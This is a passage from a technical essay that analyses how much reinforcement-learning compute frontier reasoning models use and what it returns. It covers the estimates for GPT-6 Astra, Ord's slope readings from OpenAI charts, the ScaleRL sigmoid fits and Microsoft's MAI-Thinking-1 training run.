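| Peak FLOP per second of each chip | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.5 |
| RL compute | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 300 |

The factor of 300 overstates the uncertainty, because the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, combining them in the usual way narrows the range to a factor of about 20, from roughly 5 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. This is the best argument for estimating from fragments, but it works only if each guess's range contains the true value, and DeepSeek's utilisation seems to have been below the 5% in the table.

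Estimating RL compute also requires deciding what to count. Brockman says that much of Astra's compute goes into safety and alignment. If that includes RL aimed at the model's behaviour, some of the RL compute had little to do with reasoning. According to Axios, OpenAI also told reporters that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If those models graded Astra's attempts, it is unclear whether the total should include their computation.

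Still, the fragments are enough for one conclusion about transfer, which is that Astra's RL almost certainly went far beyond the compute range studied by Yue and colleagues. They don't show how far. If each of the 460,000 attempts in that study's longest run had 10,000 tokens, the whole run would have taken about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP with a 7-billion-parameter model. The low estimate for Astra is 5,000 times that. Even if OpenAI had devoted just 1% of the GPU-time to RL, the ratio would still be about 500.

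### Whether RL compute stopped growing so quickly

Epoch AI made its 2025 estimate mainly to forecast how long RL compute could keep growing. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, with 10 times the RL compute. RL compute can grow that fast only while it is a small part of total training compute. The compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so once RL compute caught up, its growth would have to slow to roughly that rate. Epoch AI expected this to happen perhaps within a year, and suggested that progress in reasoning models might then slow as well.

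Surprisingly, the mistake about R1 makes little difference to this forecast. From 6 × 10^23 FLOP to 10^26 is a factor of about 170. At 10 times every three to five months, the range that Epoch AI used, closing that gap takes 7 to 11 months. If R1-Zero really used about 10^22, the gap is a factor of 10,000 and takes 12 to 20 months. An error of a factor of 60 in the starting point delays the catch-up by less than a year. (Both figures ignore the growth of the largest runs in the meantime.)

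The available evidence suggests that RL compute caught up with pretraining compute at some companies. xAI showed the two as equal only two months after the forecast, and Cursor and Reflection have since published figures that put the later stages of training ahead of pretraining. But Reflection's figures are in GPU-hours, and xAI and Cursor gave no clear unit, so RL may not yet have caught up in FLOP.

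The slowdown that should have followed is harder to check. If a developer uses equal compute for pretraining and RL, increasing RL tenfold while pretraining stays the same would make the whole run 5.5 times as large. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, that would take about 15 months, compared with the four months between o1 and o3. To check for the slowdown, outsiders would need RL figures in the same unit for several successive models from the same developer. OpenAI gave a multiplier for o3, which can't be compared with a GPU count for Astra.

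Cursor's twentyfold increase within a few months is consistent with the forecast, since Cursor probably started well below the limit. Growth could also have slowed for reasons unrelated to that limit. Epoch AI itself noted that developers might run out of suitable problems, or find that the experiments needed to choose good problems and rewards cost far more than the final run. It also said that better data and algorithms might have produced most of the progress so far, in which case reasoning models could keep improving quickly after growth in RL compute slowed.

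## What published performance charts say about the returns to reinforcement learning

If a developer plots test scores against RL compute, outsiders can measure the gain from each tenfold increase without knowing the absolute amounts. OpenAI released such charts for o1 and o3. Toby Ord used them in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) to argue that extra RL compute brings poor returns, and that most future gains will have to come from letting models reason for longer.

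### The two o1 curves

OpenAI published two charts in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1. One plots o1's pass@1 on the AIME against RL compute. The other plots it against inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, which grows with the number of tokens it writes. The compute axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute, but the axes have no numbers.

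Ord judged that each axis covers a factor of 100, or two tenfold steps. Over that range, inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The points in both charts lie close to a straight line, so each line has a slope:

Inference: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points per tenfold increase

RL: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase

Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. A tenfold increase in compute then adds 15 points for RL and 30 for inference, so multiplying RL compute by 10 adds as many points as multiplying inference compute by √10, or about 3. In general, multiplying RL compute by R adds as many points as multiplying inference compute by √R. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute.

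Rounding or a small error in reading the slope can change the final factor a great deal, because it changes the number of tenfold steps. At 16.5 points per step, gaining 60 points takes 3.6 steps, which is a factor of about 4,300 instead of 10,000.

### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

The launch chart for o3 covers a wider range. On a different version of the AIME, it shows o1's training over three tenfold steps and o3's over one more. The score rises from about 26% to 88% over the four steps. That is 15.5 points per step, close to the slope from the first chart, but only the last step is evidence from a new model.

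Ord also compared o1 and o3 at different token counts. If o3 had 10 times o1's RL compute, o1 should need about 3 times as many tokens to match its performance, and OpenAI's chart shows roughly that gap. He found a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench (problems from real software projects) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions).

The GPT-5 comparison doesn't really test the rule, because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He reasoned that a threefold gap in tokens would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute. But if GPT-5 had only 3 times o3's RL compute, the same gap would mean that RL and inference compute bring equal returns. If it had 100 times, the returns to RL would look even lower than he thinks.

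Both comparisons also attribute the whole difference between two models to RL. Epoch AI considers it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, probably o1's base model. If so, a better base model could account for some of o3's advantage.

### From the slopes to a forecast

Each early GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and Ord then asked how much RL it would take to match one such jump. He cited two estimates by other researchers that using 100 times the training compute improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. Under his square-root rule, the same improvement would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

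Scaling up RL was an efficient way to improve models while RL was a small part of training. In Ord's example, if RL added 1% to the compute used to train o1 and 10% to that used to train o3, total training compute rose by only about 9% between the two models. Getting the same improvement from longer answers would have tripled the compute needed for each one. RL loses this advantage once it uses as much compute as pretraining, as it may have done for Grok 4.

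He therefore predicted that another tenfold increase in RL might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap. In a November 2025 version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL.

The table separates what OpenAI published from what Ord inferred or assumed.

| Input | Where it comes from |
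|---|---|
| o1's scores along both curves | OpenAI's charts |
| Each compute axis covers a factor of 100 | Ord's reading, which a later OpenAI version of the charts confirms |
| o3 had 10 times o1's RL compute | OpenAI's launch chart, if its axis shows RL compute alone |
| o3 needs 3 times GPT-5's tokens | Ord's measurement on OpenAI's charts |
| GPT-5 had 10 times o3's RL compute | Ord's assumption |
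| o3's RL took much less compute than its pretraining | A common belief, according to Ord |
| 100 times the training is worth 1,000 times the inference | Estimates by other researchers |

### How far to trust the slopes

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI objects that the axes have no numbers, that there are only a few points, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. Ord's November version partly addresses the first objection by reproducing a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute labels. Measuring a slope doesn't require absolute units, but the choice of unit could still distort it. If the chips become less efficient as attempts grow longer, a tenfold increase in GPU-hours is less than a tenfold increase in FLOP.

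The RL curves are also limited to one mathematics competition, and Ord knew of no OpenAI training curves for other tests. His evidence on inference compute is broader. Scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several OpenAI models rise at a similar rate as inference compute increases, including on ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle test. His only argument about other developers' RL is that their models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be getting much better returns. That is weak evidence, because a developer could reach the same score with a better base model and less effective RL.

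The linear trend also can't continue, because at 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, the next such increase after o3's 88% would take the score past 100%. Ord accepts that the points are probably the middle of an S-shaped curve. Fitting such a curve to his readings changes how much more compute is needed to go from 20% to 80%, but not by enough to make RL scale well. The factor becomes about 11,000 instead of 4,300 on the o1 chart, and about 4,500 instead of 7,400 on the o3 chart. The ceiling matters more for the forecast, since a nearly perfect AIME score is little help in predicting what more RL would do on harder problems.

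Better training methods are a more serious problem for the argument. Epoch AI cites a study, run with much less compute than o1 or o3, in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI has doubled its slope since o3, RL compute now brings the same returns as inference compute, and going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to optimise RL compute while it was cheap and has probably improved since, largely through better and more varied tasks. It doesn't offer a newer training curve to confirm this.

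### Why the RL slope might be shallow

Ord connects the poor returns to his argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In pretraining, the model gets something to learn from at every token, but in RL with automatic checks it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before learning whether it succeeded.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How well does RL scale?* noticed a gap in this explanation. If RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount, the line moves right on a logarithmic axis but keeps its slope. For the line to become shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training continues. The commenter suggested that longer attempts could cause this, because the model still gets only one result per attempt.

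Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit and calculated the effect of longer attempts. In DeepSeek's R1 run, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates. If the score depends on the number of updates, this alone would halve the slope. Ord wasn't sure the calculation was right, but the commenter agreed with it and suggested controlling the length of attempts during training as a possible remedy.

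The commenter expected the true returns to be better than Ord's estimate. Ord estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining takes 100^3, or 1,000,000, times as much RL compute. The commenter guessed that the exponent would be between 1.5 and 2, which gives 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. That is still a large increase, but a developer could plausibly achieve part of it over several generations of models.

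### Trained models at the same token budget

Ord said in the same discussion that he wrote the essay partly in response to two critics. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had said that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You had said that the rise in token budgets was a one-off, and that further gains would come from more RL. Ord thinks the charts are clear evidence against both views.

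The charts are better evidence against Hendrycks's claim than against You's. They do show o3 ahead of o1 at the same number of tokens, so the disagreement with Hendrycks is about whether a threefold saving in tokens for 10 times the RL counts as "much better". You's claim is about what happens next, so charts of past models can't refute it, especially if developers have since found better ways to do RL.

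Another commenter tested the rule against an extreme case. Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times as much RL as a very early version of itself. Taken literally, Ord's rule implies that the early version would match the finished Grok 4 if it had 100 times the inference compute. The commenter doubted this, because a weaker model stops improving at some point however long it runs.

Ord replied that RL also teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, and that most of the benefit comes from this. This is sensible, but it limits the rule to models that can already use the extra tokens, and it doesn't rule out RL adding new abilities. Epoch AI, which accepts much of Ord's analysis, states that scaling RL lets a model do some tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

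### Measuring the gain in pretraining compute

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI measured the benefit of reasoning training without using any figure for RL compute. They asked how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning version, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain.

They fitted a curve that predicts score from training compute, using several ordinary models from one developer. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the training compute of the ordinary model paired with that reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1. Across the tests and model pairs they examined, the ratio was between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

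This roughly agrees with Ord's numbers. If 1,000,000 times the RL compute is worth 100 times the pretraining compute, then the 10,000-fold range on the o3 chart is worth about 22 times the pretraining compute. But Ho and Berg's range is so wide that it would also have agreed with much better or much worse returns. Their method measures the total benefit of reasoning training, not the benefit of each further increase.

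They also warn that contamination may distort the scores, that the curve ignores improvements in pretraining methods, and that nobody outside the companies can be sure which ordinary model corresponds to which reasoning model. The gain from reasoning also depends on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was 4 times as high on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no gain.

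Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, and they assumed that it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. They attributed the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thinking off to the training, and the further gain with thinking on to longer thinking. The two gains were roughly equal.

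Ord used the same data and reached a different conclusion. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token counts and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was only slightly below it. So at an equal number of tokens, the training made little difference, and most of the gain came from generating more tokens.

The two analyses differ because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes about two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Ho and Berg attribute the benefit of those tokens to training, while Ord attributes it to longer reasoning. At 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the extra tokens would be worth 9 to 14 points on an AIME-style test. Ord's comparison is better for judging performance at equal cost, but it doesn't show that training was unimportant, since the older model might not have benefited as much from the extra tokens.

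### Longer reasoning or new ability

The charts fit Yang's finding better than the other small-model findings. Yang found that extra tokens gave starting models much of the same benefit as RL. The comparison of o1 and o3 looks similar, because o1 can match o3 over part of the range by writing about 3 times as much. But it doesn't test Yang's finding directly, because o1 had already been through RL and isn't o3's base version.

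The training curve can't show whether RL taught o1 anything new. OpenAI doesn't state how many tokens the model used at each point on it, and RL often makes answers longer. In R1's run, the average attempt became 18 times as long. At the slope of o1's inference curve, 18 times the tokens would add about 38 points, more than the 33-point rise on the RL chart. Longer answers could therefore account for the whole rise, although o1's answers may have grown less than R1's, and a partly trained model may gain less from extra tokens.

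To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to test each checkpoint with the same number of tokens. Even then, a rising curve could mean that the model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve. The charts can't settle this because they show only pass@1, and the dispute over sharpening is about pass@k at high k.

In the o1 post, OpenAI also reports results for repeated attempts on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one attempt per problem and 13.4% using its most common answer across 64 attempts. o1 scored 74.4% and 83.3% by the same methods, and 93% when a separate scoring model picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

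The last figure sets a minimum for o1's pass@1000, because the scoring model can only pick a correct answer if one of the attempts contains it. Testing the sharpening claim would also require pass@1000 for o1's base model. Even if that model was GPT-4o, its 13.4% can't be used instead, because that score comes from a vote among the attempts. A model that finds the right answer in 5 of 64 attempts solves the problem under pass@64, but a more common wrong answer will often win the vote.

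### The forecast and later models

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from early February 2026, Ord expected some slowdown in 2026 but "appreciable slowing" only from 2027. Fast progress during 2026 therefore doesn't refute his forecast.

Some newer results suggest that better reasoning need not stay expensive. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. If RL compute alone had produced the token saving, it would have had to grow about 74-fold in eight months under Ord's rule. Better methods or a better base model probably contributed, so the comparison doesn't reveal the current RL slope, though it does support Epoch AI's point that costs fall quickly.

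METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of AI relative to a human at that length hasn't risen across successive frontier models. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons have doubled about every three months.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research argues that it shouldn't count as inference scaling when a model uses more tokens because its task is larger, since a person would also take longer on a larger task. On this definition, much of the recent progress isn't inference scaling, and Ord's worry about rising costs looks overstated. But these results don't measure what RL contributed, so the improvement could have come from pretraining or better tools.

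Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5 would also be a poor test of the forecast, because it would mix the effects of more RL and a new base model. Better evidence against Ord would be a training curve from a recent model, on a test where scores are still well below the maximum, showing that 10 times the RL compute raised scores clearly more than 3 times the tokens did.

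## The view that large open training runs can stand in for frontier ones

A recent OpenAI training curve would help show whether Ord is right about the returns to RL. Other teams have published long RL runs in far more detail than OpenAI has, and some researchers think these open runs can stand in for the undisclosed ones. On this view, a small-model finding that holds in much larger open runs probably holds at the frontier too, and if it fails in them, the frontier recipes hardly matter.

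This argument works only if the open runs are long enough to reveal effects that small studies miss. Their results must also depend on features they share with frontier runs rather than on one team's choice of model and data.

### A formula for the learning curve

The most thorough evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, a group from Meta and several universities. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They wanted to predict the result of a long RL run from its early part, as developers already do for pretraining, and they described the learning curve with this formula:

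R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours. R_C is the pass rate at that point, meaning the average share of correct attempts on a set of held-out problems, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. The other three values come from fitting the curve to the data:

- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
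- B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, on a logarithmic compute axis. If B is 2, a run has made 50% of its gain at C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

The problems came from Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of them, trained on the rest, and gave the model 16 attempts at each held-out problem every 100 training steps. They usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit because pass rates rise quickly and irregularly during roughly the first pass through the training problems.

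The predicted pass rate depends heavily on the choice of formula. Pretraining researchers normally use a power law, in which the remaining shortfall shrinks by a fixed proportion each time compute doubles. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of their longest run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the prediction to 74%. The sigmoid predicted 64.5% in both cases, and the run levelled off at about 65%.

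### Predicting the second half of a run

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued to 100,000. The later results followed the predicted curve closely. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, fitting the first 16,000 GPU-hours and training for 45,000. In three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so they treat 2 points as the margin of error.

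The longest run was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted values, it had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. Even if the model had started from a pass rate of zero, the second half could have added only about 3 points, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. The same calculation for Scout gives at most 6 points. The more useful result is that training stayed stable for 7,400 steps, without a late collapse or acceleration.

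The run was also far longer than those in the sharpening debate. It used batches of 2,048 instead of the usual 768. If the 2,048 counts attempts, as the 768 does, the run made about 15 million attempts, compared with 5.7 million at the usual batch size. Fifteen million would be about 33 times as many as in the longest run by Yue and colleagues and almost three times as many as DeepSeek disclosed for R1-Zero.

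The largest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours, which is still small next to what frontier hardware can supply. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, about the number OpenAI gave for Astra, would use that much GPU time in one hour. This doesn't show how long any frontier RL run lasts, but an RL stage that occupied such a cluster for one day would take 24 times as much GPU time.

### What raised the ceiling

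Khatri and colleagues began with a method close to GRPO and changed one part at a time. One of these parts was the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into parameter updates. In DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, a token can drop out of the update once its probability has moved too far. CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps every token in the update and limits how much weight each one gets. GSPO compares old and new probabilities for the whole attempt instead of token by token. CISPO and GSPO both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO.

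Numerical precision mattered about as much. The generators and trainers run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, and small errors distort it. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's output layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a researcher who hadn't made that change could easily have mistaken a rounding problem for a limit of the model.

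Larger batches, longer token limits and a larger model also raised the performance ceiling. The ceiling was 61% for the standard 8-billion-parameter run, 64.5% with either the larger batch or a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and 71% for the larger model, Scout. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute.

Other choices, such as how to average the loss, how to scale the advantages and whether to penalise long answers, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. PipelineRL, which sends new parameters to the generators while they are still writing, also made training much more efficient because fewer chips sat idle. The distinction between affecting speed and affecting the ceiling isn't always clear, though. Khatri and colleagues describe PipelineRL's ceiling as similar to the alternative's in one place and different in another. They also found that dropping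 problems the model had nearly mastered raised the ceiling.

They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were all within the 2-point margin. Going back to DAPO slowed training but hardly changed the ceiling. Even the 32-bit output layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Scout.

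So the effect of one choice depends on the rest of the recipe, which makes it harder to use an open run as a stand-in for a frontier one. If OpenAI revealed that it trained Astra with a loss like DAPO's, outsiders couldn't conclude that Astra had a low performance ceiling. The result also helps interpret the near-tie between six algorithms in the study by Yue and colleagues, since loss functions can differ a great deal at larger budgets, but differ less when the rest of the recipe is good.

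### Two curves that cross

The standard run and the run with the longer token limit show how a small experiment can pick the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues give these fitted values:

| | A | B | C_mid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 GPU-hours |
| Limit of about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 GPU-hours |

The starting pass rate isn't among the published values, so suppose it is 25% for both. The formula then gives:

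| GPU-hours | 14,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 53.3% | 32.0% |
| 16,000 | 60.0% | 51.1% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.9% |

At 16,000 GPU-hours, the shorter limit is ahead by 9 points. The curves cross at about 37,000 GPU-hours, and by 100,000 the longer limit is ahead by 3 points. The crossing point depends on where the runs are assumed to start. It would be about 28,000 GPU-hours if both started at 40%, and about 50,000 if they started at zero.

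A team could in principle predict the crossing by fitting both curves early, but at 5,000 GPU-hours the longer-limit run hasn't reached its midpoint, so its ceiling would be hard to estimate. Khatri and colleagues checked their fits on this kind of run after half of the planned budget, and most academic studies stop well before that. ProRL, one of the longest earlier runs, used about 16,000 GPU-hours.

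### Accuracy on familiar problems

The ceiling A is a limit on pass@1, so the formula doesn't show whether RL only sharpens the model, making it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Suppose a starting model can solve 80% of the held-out problems at least once in 256 attempts. RL could then raise its accuracy to 80% just by making it reliable on those problems. Every ceiling that Khatri and colleagues measured could be consistent with sharpening if the starting model could already solve enough of the problems at least once.

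They could have partly examined this by calculating pass@16 throughout training, since they made 16 attempts at each problem, but the main curves show the average pass rate. They report that the entropy of the model's output fell during every run they tracked, as expected if longer training narrows the range of solutions, but this doesn't prove that coverage shrank. Runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, yet the run with the larger batch did much better on other tests.

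Khatri and colleagues also didn't start RL from an ordinary base model. They first gave the model supervised fine-tuning on about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning, counting repeats. They don't name the 8-billion-parameter model, so outsiders can't repeat that run exactly, but anyone can download the code for fitting the curves.

The held-out problems also came from the same set as the training problems. With small batches, the pass rate on them kept rising after scores on other tests had stopped improving, so a curve can fit the pass rate well even when the model fails to generalise. Khatri and colleagues found similar curves when they trained on mathematics and code together, and Scout's AIME scores rose along with its pass rate. But each fit applies to one model and one dataset. There is no formula for how A, B and C_mid change with model size or harder problems, so the values can't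 be applied to Astra.

In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Nathan Lambert objects more specifically that the data is too easy for stronger models. His team at the Allen Institute found that 8-billion-parameter models could solve most problems of this kind after simple fine-tuning on worked reasoning. He thinks a shortage of harder problems could soon hold back open research. He also notes that the study doesn't cover the very long tasks people have in mind when they talk about using RL for scientific discovery.

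Lambert is nonetheless fairly optimistic about open work as a guide to the frontier. He describes predicting the learning curve as a poorly kept secret among leading developers and expects public methods to keep catching up. If he is right, the algorithms in open runs may soon resemble those at the frontier, but the models, tasks and budgets could still be very different.

### Microsoft's much larger run

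Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes RL on a far larger model than either one used for ScaleRL. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. The team pretrained its base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 GB200 GPUs, then added 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training. Pretraining lost 51 hours to overhead, a tenth of its total time, so the full run took about 510 hours, or 4.2 million GPU-hours.

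The team used RL to train three copies of the model separately: one on science, mathematics and competitive programming, one on software engineering and tool use, and one on helpfulness and safety. It then combined them through supervised fine-tuning on their outputs and finished with a short RL stage. The largest RL job used 4,864 GB300 chips, of which 4,096 generated attempts and 768 updated the model.

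After about 36 days, a job of that size would have used as many GPU-hours as pretraining, but the chip count doesn't show how long the job ran. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* lists the training time as not supplied by the provider.

The settings still give some idea of the scale. Each update used between 7,040 and 12,000 attempts, and Microsoft AI describes runs of thousands of updates. Three thousand updates would use between 21 and 36 million attempts, not counting those the team discarded. The science and mathematics dataset alone had more than 5 million items, roughly 100 times as many as Polaris-53K.

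Early in development, the team also found that tiny differences between the generators' and trainers' calculations sometimes built up until a run collapsed, a problem that shorter experiments might never reveal. Restarting from a slightly earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage was already in the parameters. Khatri and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch important, which suggests it is a general problem of long RL runs. Khatri's group addressed it by increasing the precision of the output layer, while Microsoft used the same 16-bit format for generators and trainers and replayed some of the generators' choices during training.

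### Straight lines and S-curves

Microsoft AI describes its progress as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. This seems to conflict with the sigmoid. In the standard run from the example above, increasing training from 2,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds about 21 points, but increasing it again to 200,000 adds less than 1.

This is probably because Microsoft kept changing the recipe. It raised the maximum length of an attempt in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and switched to newer base models. In the runs by Khatri's group, a longer limit and a larger model both raised the ceiling. Several S-curves in a row, each with a higher ceiling than the last, can look like a straight line.

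The same could be true of the nearly straight line on OpenAI's o1 chart. It might be the middle of one S-curve, as Ord thinks, or the result of a recipe that OpenAI improved during training. A single S-curve would flatten by itself, while a line produced by changes to the recipe would continue only as long as OpenAI found further improvements.

### A base model with little outside help

MAI-Base-1 is especially interesting for the sharpening debate because it began RL without deliberate training on worked reasoning from other models. Microsoft AI chose not to use any text generated by language models in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the web pages and other material it collected. All the mid-training data came from the same collection. Microsoft says it didn't distil from other companies' models later either.

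This would weaken two ways of explaining away the result of a pass@256 test. If the finished model stayed well ahead of MAI-Base-1, a defender of the sharpening view couldn't easily attribute the lead to another company's solutions. If MAI-Base-1 caught up, a critic of that view couldn't easily argue that it had absorbed the results of earlier RL. Both explanations would remain possible, because no filter can catch all the AI-written text on the web, and Microsoft used language models to prepare problems and grade some answers.

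Microsoft's own form of distillation would complicate the comparison. The team repeatedly collected successful attempts from an RL run, used them for supervised fine-tuning of a fresh pre-RL copy of the model, and then continued RL from there. It did this after crashes and when it moved to a newer base model, so the final model may have inherited solutions that RL discovered on an older one. However, MAI-Base-1 itself didn't learn from those solutions, so comparing it with the final model would show what RL contributed over several rounds of training. For most current models, outsiders can't separate that total from the effect of the last RL stage.

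The team set a target for the entropy of the model's output to keep it from becoming too uniform. The software raised the cap on how much an unlikely token's probability could increase when entropy fell below the target, and lowered it when entropy was above the target. If coverage shrinks in small-model studies because the model's attempts become too similar, a run with this control might not show the effect.

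The team also excluded very hard problems. The model first made 16 attempts at each problem. If between 5% and 80% of them succeeded, it made a full set of 128, and the problem stayed in the batch only if between 10% and 80% of those were correct. A problem that the model could solve 1% of the time would have about a 15% chance of passing the first filter and almost no chance of passing the second. RL could still make such problems solvable, but only indirectly, through what the model learned from easier ones. Cai and colleagues, by contrast, selected problems at the edge of what their models could solve.

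MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on the 2025 AIME, which shows how far this training can raise accuracy. Microsoft AI's RL learning curves plot pass@1, so they don't show whether MAI-Base-1 could already solve the same problems occasionally. The comparison of base models doesn't show this either, because it measures how well each one predicts held-out text.

Outsiders can't run the test. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* announces a public preview of the finished model on Microsoft's own platform, which doesn't provide the base version. According to LabIndex's *MAI Thinking 1*, the model has a proprietary licence and wasn't on Hugging Face at release. DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft strikes out on its own* lists the full set of datasets and data providers as undisclosed. The report is open in that anyone can read how the training worked, but nobody outside Microsoft can check its effects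 on the model.

### Models that outsiders can download

Other developers release weights but explain less about the training. Microsoft AI compared base models using weights from Hugging Face, including Kimi-K2-Base from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base and a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The comparison also included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Researchers can therefore study some very large base models without asking a frontier developer for access.

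Testing a large open model such as Kimi K2 at pass@256 would be affordable. Running the 821-problem test described earlier on both the base and finished versions would take about 420,000 attempts, or 4.2 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the test would require about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. On H100s running at 5% of their peak speed, that would take around 1,500 GPU-hours and cost $3,000 at $2 an hour.

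The model is hard to run because it has a trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of more than a dozen H100s. Yue and colleagues dropped their plan to test R1-Zero because it ran too slowly.

Interpreting the scores would be harder than paying for them. Between a base model and its latest finished version, a developer may do more pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and distillation, any of which could give the finished version a lead. R1-Zero avoids this problem because DeepSeek used only RL after the base model and has published the main settings. It is probably the best large model on which outsiders can test sharpening today, although it dates from January 2025 and its RL run was shorter than the longest one by Khatri's group.

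Olmo 3 is easier to interpret than any of these models because its open data and checkpoints let researchers check for contamination and follow coverage from one stage to the next. But its largest version has only 32 billion parameters, the same size as the largest models Yue and colleagues tested. Reflection's Beam has a much larger RL stage, but its GPU count alone doesn't show which abilities came from RL. So far, the projects with the most complete records tend not to have the largest RL runs.

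Undisclosed data is a problem even when the weights are available, as Mozilla's review of open releases showed. If a base model did well at high k, researchers would have to rule out memorisation indirectly, as they did with Qwen2.5. Testing the model on new problems would help rule out memorisation, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned its methods from another model's reasoning.

### Distillation and the distance to the frontier

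Some open-weight models now score about as well as recent closed ones. Microsoft AI collected these percentages, mostly from the developers' own model cards:

| Model | GPQA Diamond (science) | SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.5 | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90.1 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 86.2 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 84.2 | 52.8 | 46.0 |
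| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | 57.7 | 75.1 |

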